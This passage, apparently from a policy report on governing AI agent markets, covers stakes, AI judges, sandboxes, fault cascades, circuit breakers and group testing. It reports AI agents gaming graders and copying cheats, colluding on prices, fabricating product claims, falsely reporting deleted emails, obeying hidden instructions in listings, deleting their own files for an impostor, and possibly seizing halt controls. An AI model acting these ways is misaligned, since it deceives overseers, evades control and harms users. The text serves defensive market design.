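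Even a stake that the agent gets back has a cost, because the owner can't use the money while it is locked up. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this cost in a model of agents that can abandon their identities. In the model, a good reputation attracts more business, which gives an agent more to lose but also more to steal, so the stake rises with the value of the work. Suppose an agent handles $1,000, could steal $800 of it and would earn a $50 fee for honest work. If the agent always loses its stake when it steals, and locking up money costs 2% of the amount, the stake must exceed $765 to make theft less profitable than one honest job. Locking up that much would cost an honest agent about $15 of its $50 fee. Gatta and colleagues suggest that the market could pay interest on stakes to reduce this burden.

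A large deposit can exclude smaller owners entirely. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, calculates that a high-risk task would need a stake of about $376,000, and concludes that only owners with cheap capital could take part. It also acknowledges that the stakes in its prototype are too small to deter anyone when real money is involved.

The market also has to decide who gets a forfeited stake. If rivals receive it, they can profit from false accusations. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a scheme for reinforcement-learning agents, shares part of the money equally among the agents it hasn't flagged and destroys the rest. If five of 100 agents lose $10 each and the scheme shares half the total, each of the other 95 gets only 26 cents. A victim should get compensation, but no more than the loss it can prove, because a larger payment would give it a reason to invent breaches.

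### Smart contracts and outside judges

In an operated market, the operator can hold the stakes. On a permissionless network, a smart contract can hold them and release them when certain conditions are met. Neither party can take the money back early unless the code allows it. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in February 2026, handles payments for jobs in four steps:

1. The client locks the payment in the contract.
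2. The provider submits the work.
3. An evaluator accepts or rejects it.
4. The contract pays the provider or refunds the client.

A contract can verify by itself that a payment arrived before a deadline, because the ledger records both, but it can't verify that a summary is accurate. For complex work, Tomašev and colleagues propose an AI judge that would receive the work and the contract's terms and return a pass or a fail. The contract would then carry out the verdict, even if it was wrong.

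AI judges are reliable when they can compare work with a known answer. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) asked three models whether reports described known flaws in smart contracts. All three accepted all 120 valid reports. The two newer models each accepted one of 120 incorrect reports and one of 120 reports that tried to manipulate the judge, while the oldest accepted three incorrect reports and four manipulative ones.

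Judges are much less consistent without a clear standard. When three models scored the same set of answers in *TraderBench* (2026), their scores differed by nearly 29 points on knowledge-retrieval questions, but by 0.3 points on cryptocurrency trading, where the score depended on measured performance.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Agents could change bookings and orders, but were supposed to do so only when company policy allowed it. The main judge, a small model from 2025, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a case twice, but agreed with the benchmark's answer key in only 56.2% of cases. In a sample of 120 cases, two people found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, probably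 because the conversations ended politely. It did no better when it could read the company's policy.

The strongest judge that Im tested passed six of the 11 cases. Given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct cases. If a breach gained $1,000, using that judge with the policy would require a stake of more than $2,000, and honest agents would lose over $1,000 a job. A simple program caught all 11 without a model by checking for changes in cases where there should have been none. It had to know in advance which cases called for a change, and it couldn't tell whether an expected change was the right one. But a market could write such rules for many routine jobs and use AI judges only for the rest. Eleven cases are too few for precise error rates, and the two people disagreed about policy in about a quarter of the sample, even after meeting to agree on criteria.

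Judges also believe agents that only claim to have done the work. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), an audit by an AI model found 143 favourable scores that the records didn't support. In some cases, the agent had written what looked like a tool command but had never run the tool. A judge like this would have paid the tester that skipped its tests. Letting the judge rerun the tests itself would help, although *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that gather their own evidence, found that their advantage over simpler judges was uneven.

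### Corrupting the judge

Yang and colleagues describe four ways to corrupt an evaluator. A provider can bribe it. An attacker can fill the pool of evaluators with false identities, or secretly run both the evaluator and the provider. An attacker who sees a pending evaluator assignment can also get another transaction onto the blockchain first and substitute a malicious evaluator.

Bribery is tempting because a verdict is worth far more to the provider than to the judge. If a judge earns $5 for deciding whether a provider keeps its $10,000 stake, the provider could offer a $1,000 bribe and still be $9,000 better off than if it lost the stake. The market can make bribery harder by randomly choosing several judges, with different owners and different models, after the provider has submitted the work.

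Judges could also put down their own stakes. In *TRUST* (2026), human auditors who vote against the majority may lose money, and the risk is higher for those with poor reputations. But this rewards agreement rather than accuracy. If a clever fraud fools most of the auditors, the one who notices it may be the only one to lose money. A better design would mix in some jobs with known answers and penalise judges for getting those wrong.

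### Where deposits don't deter

A stake can be large enough to remove the profit from a breach but too small to pay for the damage. An agent might save $100 by skipping a safety check and cause a $50 million accident. A $10,000 stake could persuade a calculating owner not to skip the check, but it would cover only 0.02% of the loss if the accident happened anyway. It also would do nothing to prevent accidents that the owner didn't foresee. For harm on that scale, the market has to limit what agents can do.

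Some owners would lose nothing they value by forfeiting a stake. A company close to bankruptcy may gamble with its stake because its creditors would otherwise get the money, a criminal can put down stolen funds, and someone who wants to cause a disaster may not care about money at all.

An owner may also profit from an agent's misconduct outside the market. For example, an agent could sabotage a drug trial and its owner could make $1 million by betting against the company's shares. If the chance of proving the sabotage were 10%, the stake would have to be more than $10 million to deter it. The market's operators can't set such a stake correctly because they don't know about the bet.

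Finally, a stake gives the owner a reason to behave, but the agent makes the decisions. An agent controlled by a hacker, or one with a goal its owner didn't intend, may ignore the loss. Even an agent trying to make money may not connect the penalty with what it did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which AI sellers wrote their own product listings. The sellers made up features even when instructed to be honest. The market lowered a seller's rating when customers complained, which reduced its sales, but this alone barely changed how much the sellers lied. When a seller whose rating had dropped also received a note suggesting that it reconsider its recent behaviour, the share of false claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model.

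The experiment used older models, and its penalty was a loss of reputation instead of a deposit, but owners should probably still make sure that their agents learn about any penalty and its cause. Because some complaints were mistaken, honest sellers lost 4% to 11% of their sales when penalties counted every complaint, or nearly every one. They lost no sales under a rule that ignored complaint rates below about 7.5%, a little above the rate of mistaken complaints.

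Agents may also keep an old habit after the reward for it ends. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had colluded for a reward kept colluding after the experimenters withdrew it, although their private reasoning showed they had read the announcement of the change. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. When a market changes its penalties, owners may therefore also need to reset their agents' memories.

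### Fines and stakes in practice

The best evidence that penalties can work comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of agents ran two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by taking one product each. Without any rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion, and a ban in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs when a program watched for signs that the firms were dividing the market and responded with a warning, then a fine and finally a suspension.

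Milder collusion remained, since the average collusion score fell only from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The agents received a notice every round about their status and the penalties they faced, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The program also had access to every price and quantity, whereas some of that evidence would be unavailable in a real market.

There is less evidence on stakes than on fines like these. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a system in which agents forfeit their stakes if an automated process confirms a breach. Agents can also lose their stakes for failing to hand over their records, so a dishonest agent can't escape the penalty by hiding evidence. The system runs on a blockchain that only approved members can join. Hu and colleagues measured how well the system detected attacks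 and how fast it recorded them, but not whether the threat of losing a stake made agents behave better. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another proposal for agent economies, leaves the right size of stakes to future research.

No published study appears to have tested stakes among AI agents in a live market. Some platforms don't yet have the means to run such a test. Agentverse, for example, has payments and star ratings but no service guarantees backed by smart contracts, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). An operator could test stakes by randomly assigning different amounts to similar low-value jobs and auditing every job. Until someone does, the deterrence condition is a reasonable way to estimate a minimum stake, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will respond to that stake.

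### Why careful agents may lose business

Penalties apply only to breaches that somebody proves. If most carelessness goes unnoticed, the dishonest tester and others like it can still undercut careful agents. Suppose a careful software test costs $10 to carry out and a careless one $4. Buyers would pay $12 for a careful test and $6 for a careless one, but can't tell which they are getting. If half the testers are careful, buyers will pay at most the average, $9. The careful testers can't cover their costs, so they leave. Buyers then expect every test to be careless and pay no more than $6. This is adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the market for used cars.

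Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. If a certificate adds $1 to the cost of each job, a careful tester could charge up to $12 for work that costs it $11. But an agent could be careful during the examination and then save $6 on every later job by being careless, so the certifier needs to make unannounced checks and require a stake. If it checks 1% of jobs and always recognises carelessness, the stake must exceed $600. Without such checks, certificates may attract the least trustworthy agents, as TRUSTe's privacy badges did.

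The higher price is also an assumption. Tomašev and colleagues don't test whether buyers would pay it, and they admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are often hard to estimate in advance. Buyers have even less reason to pay for safety that protects somebody else. If a careless job has one chance in 10,000 of doing $70,000 of damage to outsiders, the expected harm is $7, but the buyer doesn't bear it. A $7 charge on each job by an uncertified agent would raise the cost of careless work from $4 to $11, the same as for certified careful work, and a slightly higher charge would make careful work cheaper. An operator could impose this charge on everyone in its market, but on a permissionless network, careless agents and their customers could trade without paying it.

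## Isolating parts of a network and stopping it

A charge can make careless work unprofitable, but it can't stop a fault that is already spreading from one agent to the next. Containing it requires barriers between parts of the network and someone who can slow or halt the agents behind them.

### Sealed and partly open sandboxes

A sealed sandbox has no connection to the outside. Researchers can watch agents misbehave in one without risk to anyone else, but the agents can't buy materials, answer customers or move real money. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues say a fully sealed agent economy would be useless. They expect high-risk industries may have to test agents in a sealed sandbox first, while low-risk ones may not need to.

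A partly open sandbox has a short list of connections, and a program or a person checks what passes through each. The drug company's agents could read journals through an approved service instead of the open web, and an employee could approve every order for chemicals. Owners benefit from each connection, but outsiders may suffer any harm it lets out, so owners will tend to open too many. A designer should therefore make owners justify each one. Agents that analyse proteins, for example, rarely need to email strangers.

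Money is one of these connections. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a separate currency for agents could partly insulate the human economy from a crash in the agents' economy. Suppose the market lets its members exchange at most $1 million worth of this currency for dollars each day. A thief who stole $50 million worth in an hour could cash out only $1 million that day, but honest owners would also have to wait for their earnings.

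Designers also have to test whether a sandbox isolates anything. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, examined public tools for evaluating agents. One tool puts each agent in its own container, a walled-off environment for running programs. But by default it connected the containers to a shared network, so a program in one could read a file in another. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network prevented this, as did giving each container a separate network, which another tool did. OpenAI also intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work in isolation.

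### How a fault spreads

A fault can be a false figure that agents repeat or an unsafe plan that they copy. The average number of new cases that each faulty agent causes is

R = contacts × probability of acceptance

Suppose a faulty agent contacts 10 others and each accepts the fault with probability 0.2. R is then 2, so new cases double at every step, and the tenth step adds 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000. With 4 contacts, R is 0.8 and each step adds fewer cases than the one before. An outbreak then averages 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first.

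These figures are averages. Even when R is 2, about 16% of outbreaks die out by chance, so a fault that disappeared in one test may spread in the next. The formula also assumes that every contact is with a new agent, but in a real network, growth slows once faulty agents mostly contact others that already have the fault.

Reducing contacts between agents also gives them fewer chances to correct each other. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) gives an example with 32 agents, each of which is right 65% of the time. An agent needs 16 contacts for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If each link exposes its recipient to an error 0.12 times on average and recipients accept a third of the errors, agents can have up to 24 contacts before each error spreads to one or more other agents on average (R ≥ 1). If recipients accept two thirds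 of the errors, the limit is 12 contacts, which is fewer than the 16 needed for accuracy, so no network meets both requirements. The example assumes that the agents' votes are independent, which would not be true of copies of one model.

More links are harmful here because each link adds messages. Niu and colleagues prove that if every agent instead has a fixed number of messages to divide among its contacts, adding contacts doesn't change R. A market can therefore limit how many messages each agent sends and still let it choose its partners.

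### Experiments on cascades

Niu and colleagues also gave a false answer to one of six copies of the model grok-4.3. The answer spread directly to an average of 0.67 other agents when each agent had two contacts, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five. In each case, a third of the first agent's contacts accepted it. But the researchers had told the agents how reliable each source was, and the agents followed those numbers exactly, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often agents would normally believe a false claim.

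In a less controlled test, *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice in groups of agents built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some groups that included a reviewer. In two frameworks with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

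Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform with over 100 agents. In a test group of six, a malicious message reached every agent and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents ran out of permitted actions. The platform's 30-minute wait between forum posts didn't slow the message, because it spread through direct messages. Microsoft Research recommends limiting how many times agents can pass a message on. If each affected agent affects two others on average (R = 2), a limit of three steps would allow an average of 14 further cases. The platform would have to track the request rather than its exact wording, because agents often rephrase what they forward.

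Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents continue unsafe work that another agent has begun. Across 20 scenarios, four models took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they received another agent's unfinished work with a harmful step pending. This second rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when somebody asked them directly to do the same harmful thing. The researchers produced the unsafe work with a modified model, ran each test once, and didn't observe an outbreak that started by itself. Still, an agent's good record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that it will refuse to continue a faulty agent's unsafe work.

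### Compartments and gateways

A market can divide its agents into compartments and make messages between them pass through a gateway that checks them. Suppose 10,000 agents are split into 100 compartments of 100, and a fault reaches every agent in its own compartment. If each of those agents contacts one agent elsewhere and the acceptance rate is still 0.2, the fault starts about 20 outbreaks in other compartments. If the gateway blocked 90% of these messages, each outbreak would still start about two more, and the number of outbreaks would keep doubling. The gateway would have to block more than 95% for each outbreak to start fewer than one more on average. With compartments of 20 agents, blocking more than 75% would be enough.

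Small compartments are safer, but more of the useful messages have to wait at a gateway to be checked. Designers can reduce the delay by keeping agents that often work together in the same compartment, unless their combined permissions would be dangerous. They can also make checking easier by restricting what a message can contain. If the analysis compartment can send only a number and a date, its messages can't contain a hidden instruction, although the number may still be wrong.

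Xie and colleagues tested a stricter version that checked every message. Their program split messages into claims, compared each one with claims it had already confirmed, and blocked contradictions. In some settings, it also looked for outside evidence. It kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

Shared flaws can defeat both measures. A gateway that blocks 99% of faults in a test may let the same unfamiliar fault through every time. A bad update to a model that all the agents use can reach every compartment without passing through a gateway. Nagaraj (2026) similarly concludes in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that separating financial agents affects contagion, but the risk from a shared model remains until someone prevents the failure or ends the agents' dependence on that model.

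### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker slows or halts activity automatically when a measured quantity passes a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring how often agents trade, whether one group is taking an unusual share of resources, and how fast agents are creating new tools. The response could have four levels:

| Level | Response | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delay messages, raise charges or limit the fastest agents | Traffic is unusual and nobody knows why |
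| 2 | Close the gateways of one compartment | The fault seems to be in one place |
| 3 | Disable risky functions everywhere, such as agents changing their own code | The fault has spread or agents are multiplying |
| 4 | Pause everything except essential services | The other measures have failed |

Slowing messages can greatly reduce how many cases occur before anyone responds. If R is 2 and each step takes a minute, one initial case grows to a total of 2,047 after ten minutes, but to only seven if a delay stretches each step to five minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action to give people and other agents time to respond.

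A full pause, the highest level, needs the strongest evidence, so it should require a second, independent warning sign. A circuit breaker that checks the market every minute, with one false alarm in 10,000 checks, will trigger by mistake about once a week. Owners could tolerate a brief slowdown that often, but they would soon demand the removal of a rule that closed the whole market.

Financial markets have decades of experience with trading halts. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down sharply, and they largely recovered within about half an hour. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. A very short pause can be enough to interrupt programs that are reacting to each other.

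A badly designed threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause when a share index had moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. Once the first pause ended, investors had a reason to sell before the second limit stopped trading. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule. US exchanges set their limits further apart, with pauses at falls of 7% and 13% and closure at 20%. Agents that expect a halt might also rush to act before it, for example by moving money or copying themselves elsewhere. A market should therefore leave wide gaps between levels and restrict such actions first.

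Halting one part of a network can also disrupt the rest. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, which made it harder for traders to price related funds that were still open.

The comparison with finance is limited because an agent can continue working outside its market, whereas nobody can trade on a closed exchange. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that automatic breakers with a quick reset suit accidents, which end when the connection between systems is broken. For an opponent that adapts, it recommends a planned series of stronger measures. Overseers may not know whether they face an accident or an opponent when the alarm goes off, so it is safer to trigger the breaker automatically and let a person decide when to reset it, as Tomašev and colleagues propose for larger halts.

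### Stopping delegated work

Suppose the drug company learns that its analyst's agent is using falsified data and stops that agent. The tester runs on another owner's machine, so it keeps running, and so do any agents it has hired. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want markets to track all delegated work. Every job could carry the number of the original task, and agents could refuse unregistered jobs. A stop order would then follow the chain from the top down, because an agent whose helper was stopped first might hire another.

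Some agents won't receive the order to stop or will ignore it. If their credentials expire every ten minutes, an overseer can still cut them off within that time by refusing to renew the credentials, though the agents keep any data they have already copied. The system that renews credentials needs a backup, since its failure would stop every agent in the market.

Stopping an agent can hurt people who depend on it. A hospital whose agent orders medicines needs a fallback, such as repeating the last approved order until staff take over. If an agent is stopped after paying for laboratory time but before booking the slot, someone has to complete the booking or reverse the payment. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a full pause. The operator should agree on a list of essential activities beforehand, because every owner will claim during an emergency that their agent's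 work is essential.

Restarting an agent can bring the fault back. Wu and colleagues found that agents resuming unsafe work often carried out the harmful step, so an agent should restart from a record saved before the fault, not from the point where it stopped. It should also check which payments went through, or it may pay twice. The operator can then reopen one compartment at a time. Recovery is easier when the halt comes early. In one framework, Xie and colleagues found that correcting an error at the second step left one round of contaminated work, while correcting it at the sixth left an average of 3.9 rounds.

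The table shows how far a halt would reach in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can halt what | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Single-operator swarm | The operator or its cloud provider can stop every agent on its machines | Programs that agents have placed on other computers |
| Operated agent market | The operator can close the platform; owners can stop their own agents | Agents on owners' machines and deals made elsewhere |
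| Permissionless network | Owners and hosts can stop individual agents | The rest of the network |
| Decentralised training | The organiser can stop accepting contributions | Training by contributors who have kept a copy of the model |

The operator of a market can extend its control by contract. The contract could require owners to obey a stop order within fiveminutes, and the operator could test them without warning and suspend those who fail.

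### Halting a permissionless network

Participants can change a network's rules by agreeing to run new software. In June 2016, a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that operated through smart contracts on Ethereum, and took currency worth about $50 million. On 20 July, more than a month later, most participants switched to software that reversed the theft. They had time only because the fund's rules locked the stolen money for several weeks. A minority rejected the change and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

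The parties that run a network can agree to stop it much faster if there are few of them. In October 2022, a thief created about $570 million of currency on BNB Smart Chain, and the 26 active validators, the parties that confirmed its transactions, halted the blockchain within hours. But a network that 26 parties can stop is less decentralised than one that nobody can stop. Halting a blockchain also stops only its payments and records, so the agents can keep working and pay each other on another blockchain.

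Governments and campaigners can pressure hosting companies instead. In November 2022, the German host Hetzner cut off computers with about a fifth of the voting power on Solana, another blockchain. Solana kept running because it stops only when more than a third of the voting power is offline. Several large hosts acting together might have stopped it.

Payment services are another target. In August 2022, the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a smart-contract service that hides where money came from. Circle, which issues the digital currency USDC, froze USDC at the listed addresses, and GitHub removed the project's code. Use of the service fell, but the contracts kept working because nobody could switch them off. In 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the government had exceeded its authority by sanctioning those contracts.

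Some copies will probably survive any such campaign. If 500 hosts each have a 99% chance of complying with an order, the chance that all comply is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or less than 1%, though on average only five would refuse. As with self-sovereign agents, this pressure can reduce ordinary crime or spam, but it is not enough if one surviving copy could cause a catastrophe.

Founders could build a pause function into the network before launch. Whoever held the key to that function would then have some of an operator's power, so the founders would have to decide whom to trust with it.

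### Who should hold the power to halt

A single key-holder can act fastest, but might halt a competitor's agents for profit, lose the key or be asleep when someone needs to stop the market. Requiring several independent people to agree reduces these risks. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of misusing the key during a year and a 5% chance of being unavailable in an emergency.

| Rule | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance that nobody can halt the market |
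|---|---|---|
| One key-holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 0.003% |

A market can usually recover from a wrongful halt, but the harm from a missed one may be irreversible. It would therefore be better to let any two of the five order a halt that expires after a day, and to require four to extend it. A majority would be the obvious choice if both mistakes were equally bad.

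These figures depend on the key-holders being independent. Ronin, a network for moving digital money between blockchains, required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. In March 2022, thieves stole over $600 million because one company held four of the keys and still had access to a fifth. Key-holders should have different employers and store their keys on different systems. Even then, gathering two people could take half an hour, so automatic breakers have to respond during the first minutes.

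A public authority could compel hosts and rival platforms to stop together, and courts could hold the authority to account. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days. But an authority may act slowly and can't command hosts abroad, and a government could use a halt to silence its critics. Stock exchanges apply automatic halts under rules that a regulator has approved. An agent market could do the same. Independent key-holders would decide on longer halts, and only a court or regulator could extend those beyond a few days.

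Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could also take over the power to halt the network. An agent that can edit the stop system or issue its own credentials can make a halt ineffective, so the controls should run on separate machines that no agent can change. Key-holders also need direct access to the logs, because if they rely on summaries written by agents, they may not learn of a problem that requires a halt.

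Even without an attack, customers' dependence on the market could make it harder to halt. If stopping it would cost them $1 billion a day, key-holders will hesitate even when the evidence is strong. Regular drills that halt one compartment at a time would show which services can't yet manage without their agents, while an interruption would still do little harm.

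## Testing and monitoring group behaviour

Key-holders can halt a dangerous market only if somebody notices the danger. The best time to notice it is before release, but testing agents one at a time misses behaviour that appears only when they see each other's work.

### Why testing agents singly isn't enough

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents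 that saw only honest work.

Checking the work didn't fully stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. The reviewer would have scored almost perfectly if tested alone. Vaid suggests that agents may learn a method from the file, which would explain why they copy even rejected cheats. Removing rejected cheats from the file might therefore work better than labelling them, though Vaid didn't test this.

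Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all used the same kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A designer therefore has to test the models and tasks the real system will use.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from three incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, that safety properties often don't carry over from single agents to groups. In another of the incidents, hackers split an attack among several agents to get past safeguards.

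### What a group test should include

A designer can build a group test in four steps:

1. Choose realistic tasks that take long enough for agents to build on each other's work. Afterwards, check the files, accounts and payments, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed.
2. Include agents with different owners, models and goals. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, but stumble when they have to deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals. A test in which one orchestrator directs everybody would miss this.
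3. Add hostile participants that lie, impersonate owners, flood others with requests or hide instructions in their messages.
4. Vary the size of the group and the ways its members can communicate, changing one thing at a time.

Vaid's results show why the last step has to be so careful. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated, against 7% of lone agents. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions, rather than from belonging to a team. The sentence said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Team size alone had little effect. With an empty file, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 did in teams of 256.

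Communication mattered much more. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, no agent cheated, so a designer who had tested the network only on that problem would have concluded that it was safe.

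Testers also have to repeat each test. If a failure occurs in one run out of ten, testers who do five runs have a 59% chance of missing it. Rarer failures can take hundreds of runs to find. Testers can afford that many for a simulated market with cheap models but not for a swarm of 10,000 agents, so the largest groups will go into use with less testing than small ones.

### A simulated market

Microsoft built a market for this kind of test. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents looked for a meal or a building contractor, and businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. The smaller market had 33 fictional customers and 99 fictional businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

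They scored each purchase as

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants live music and a dish that costs $11 on average, the value is $22. Paying $10 for the dish gives a benefit of $12 at a restaurant with live music and a loss of $10 at one without it.

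When the market showed agents only the three best businesses for each request, the better models came close to the highest possible total benefit. With an ordinary search, longer lists made customers worse off. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see, and the longer lists contained more unsuitable ones.

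The agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from a faster computer than from better food or lower prices. A test with one customer and one business couldn't reveal this, because there would be only one offer to accept. The operator could rerun the market with offers collected for a minute and delivered together in random order, to see whether the agents then compare them.

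Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate agents by inventing awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding instructions in their descriptions that told agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models may do better in all these tests. The simulated agents also didn't adapt to what had happened before, so businesses couldn't build a reputation and rivals couldn't learn to collude.

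### Attacks on live agents

Simulations contain only the attacks that their designers think of. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers instead spent two weeks trying to break six agents with several different owners. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model a memory, tools and messaging accounts. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts, could run any command on their own virtual machines, and could rewrite their own instructions.

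The paper describes eleven failures. In one, a researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, partly on designing a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. The conversation would have cost only 60 cents at $10 per million tokens, but the agents had no rule for ending it.

In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" in a document that the researcher could edit later. The researcher then added a holiday on which Ash should make other agents shut down. Ash tried to do so, and also shared the document with another agent without being asked. Agents could also spread caution. When one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked manipulative, the two agreed on a stricter safety policy.

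Attacks often failed at first and succeeded later. The agent Ash recognised an impostor who used its owner's display name in a channel where they had already talked. When the impostor opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name and deleted its own memory and instruction files. Testers should therefore repeat an attack in every channel that the agents use. They also shouldn't rely on agents' own reports. Ash claimed to have deleted an email containing a secret, but its owner found it still in the mailbox.

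Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, so their study shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are. Their agents had unusually broad permissions and unreliable software, and people started most of the agents' activity. A designer who wants to know how often these failures happen needs repeated tests like Microsoft's.

### Cheating and whistleblowing in a swarm

Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the researchers asked 100 agents to solve mathematical conjectures and told them not to trick the program that graded their proofs. The agents had a message board, a shared knowledge library and private messages. Within an hour, some had found a way to cheat and shared it through the library and messages. One trick turned an unsolved conjecture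 into a trivially true statement.

As the cheating spread, other agents began to oppose it without human prompting. They checked the fraudulent proofs, warned their peers, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the grader. But as Vaid notes in discussing the study, they lacked the tools to stop the cheating.

The DeepMind researchers conclude that developers should give agents attractive channels that people can monitor, because agents without legitimate channels will create hidden ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face created an unsanctioned message board, which fits this argument but doesn't prove that an approved board would have kept them from creating their own.

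The DeepMind swarm shows that agents can use open channels to share evidence of cheating as well as the cheat itself. One case study can't show whether the cheat would have spread more slowly without those channels, how often other swarms would produce whistleblowers, or whether the whistleblowers would eventually win. The Indian Express suggests that swarms may be less likely to misbehave when they govern themselves, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Because a single company ran this swarm, the study provides little evidence about agents whose owners have conflicting interests.

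Vaid's experiments suggest that whistleblowing reduces cheating, and that it works better before the system accepts a cheat than after. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 12% when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A swarm therefore needs a quick way for honest agents to have work suspended before the grader accepts it. The designer would have to limit its use, since a dishonest agent could also have a rival's correct proof suspended.

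The DeepMind researchers also recommend rules that the group helps to choose and graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher if the offence continues. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found both in communities that had managed fisheries and irrigation systems successfully for generations. The Indian Express describes both as proposals that the experiment did not test. The best test of graduated sanctions among AI agents comes from research on collusion.

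### Collusion without an agreement

Firms can keep prices high without discussing them. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists published a simulation in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs couldn't exchange messages, and nobody had told them to collude. They still learned to charge more than competitive prices. If one program cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and then all gradually returned to high prices.

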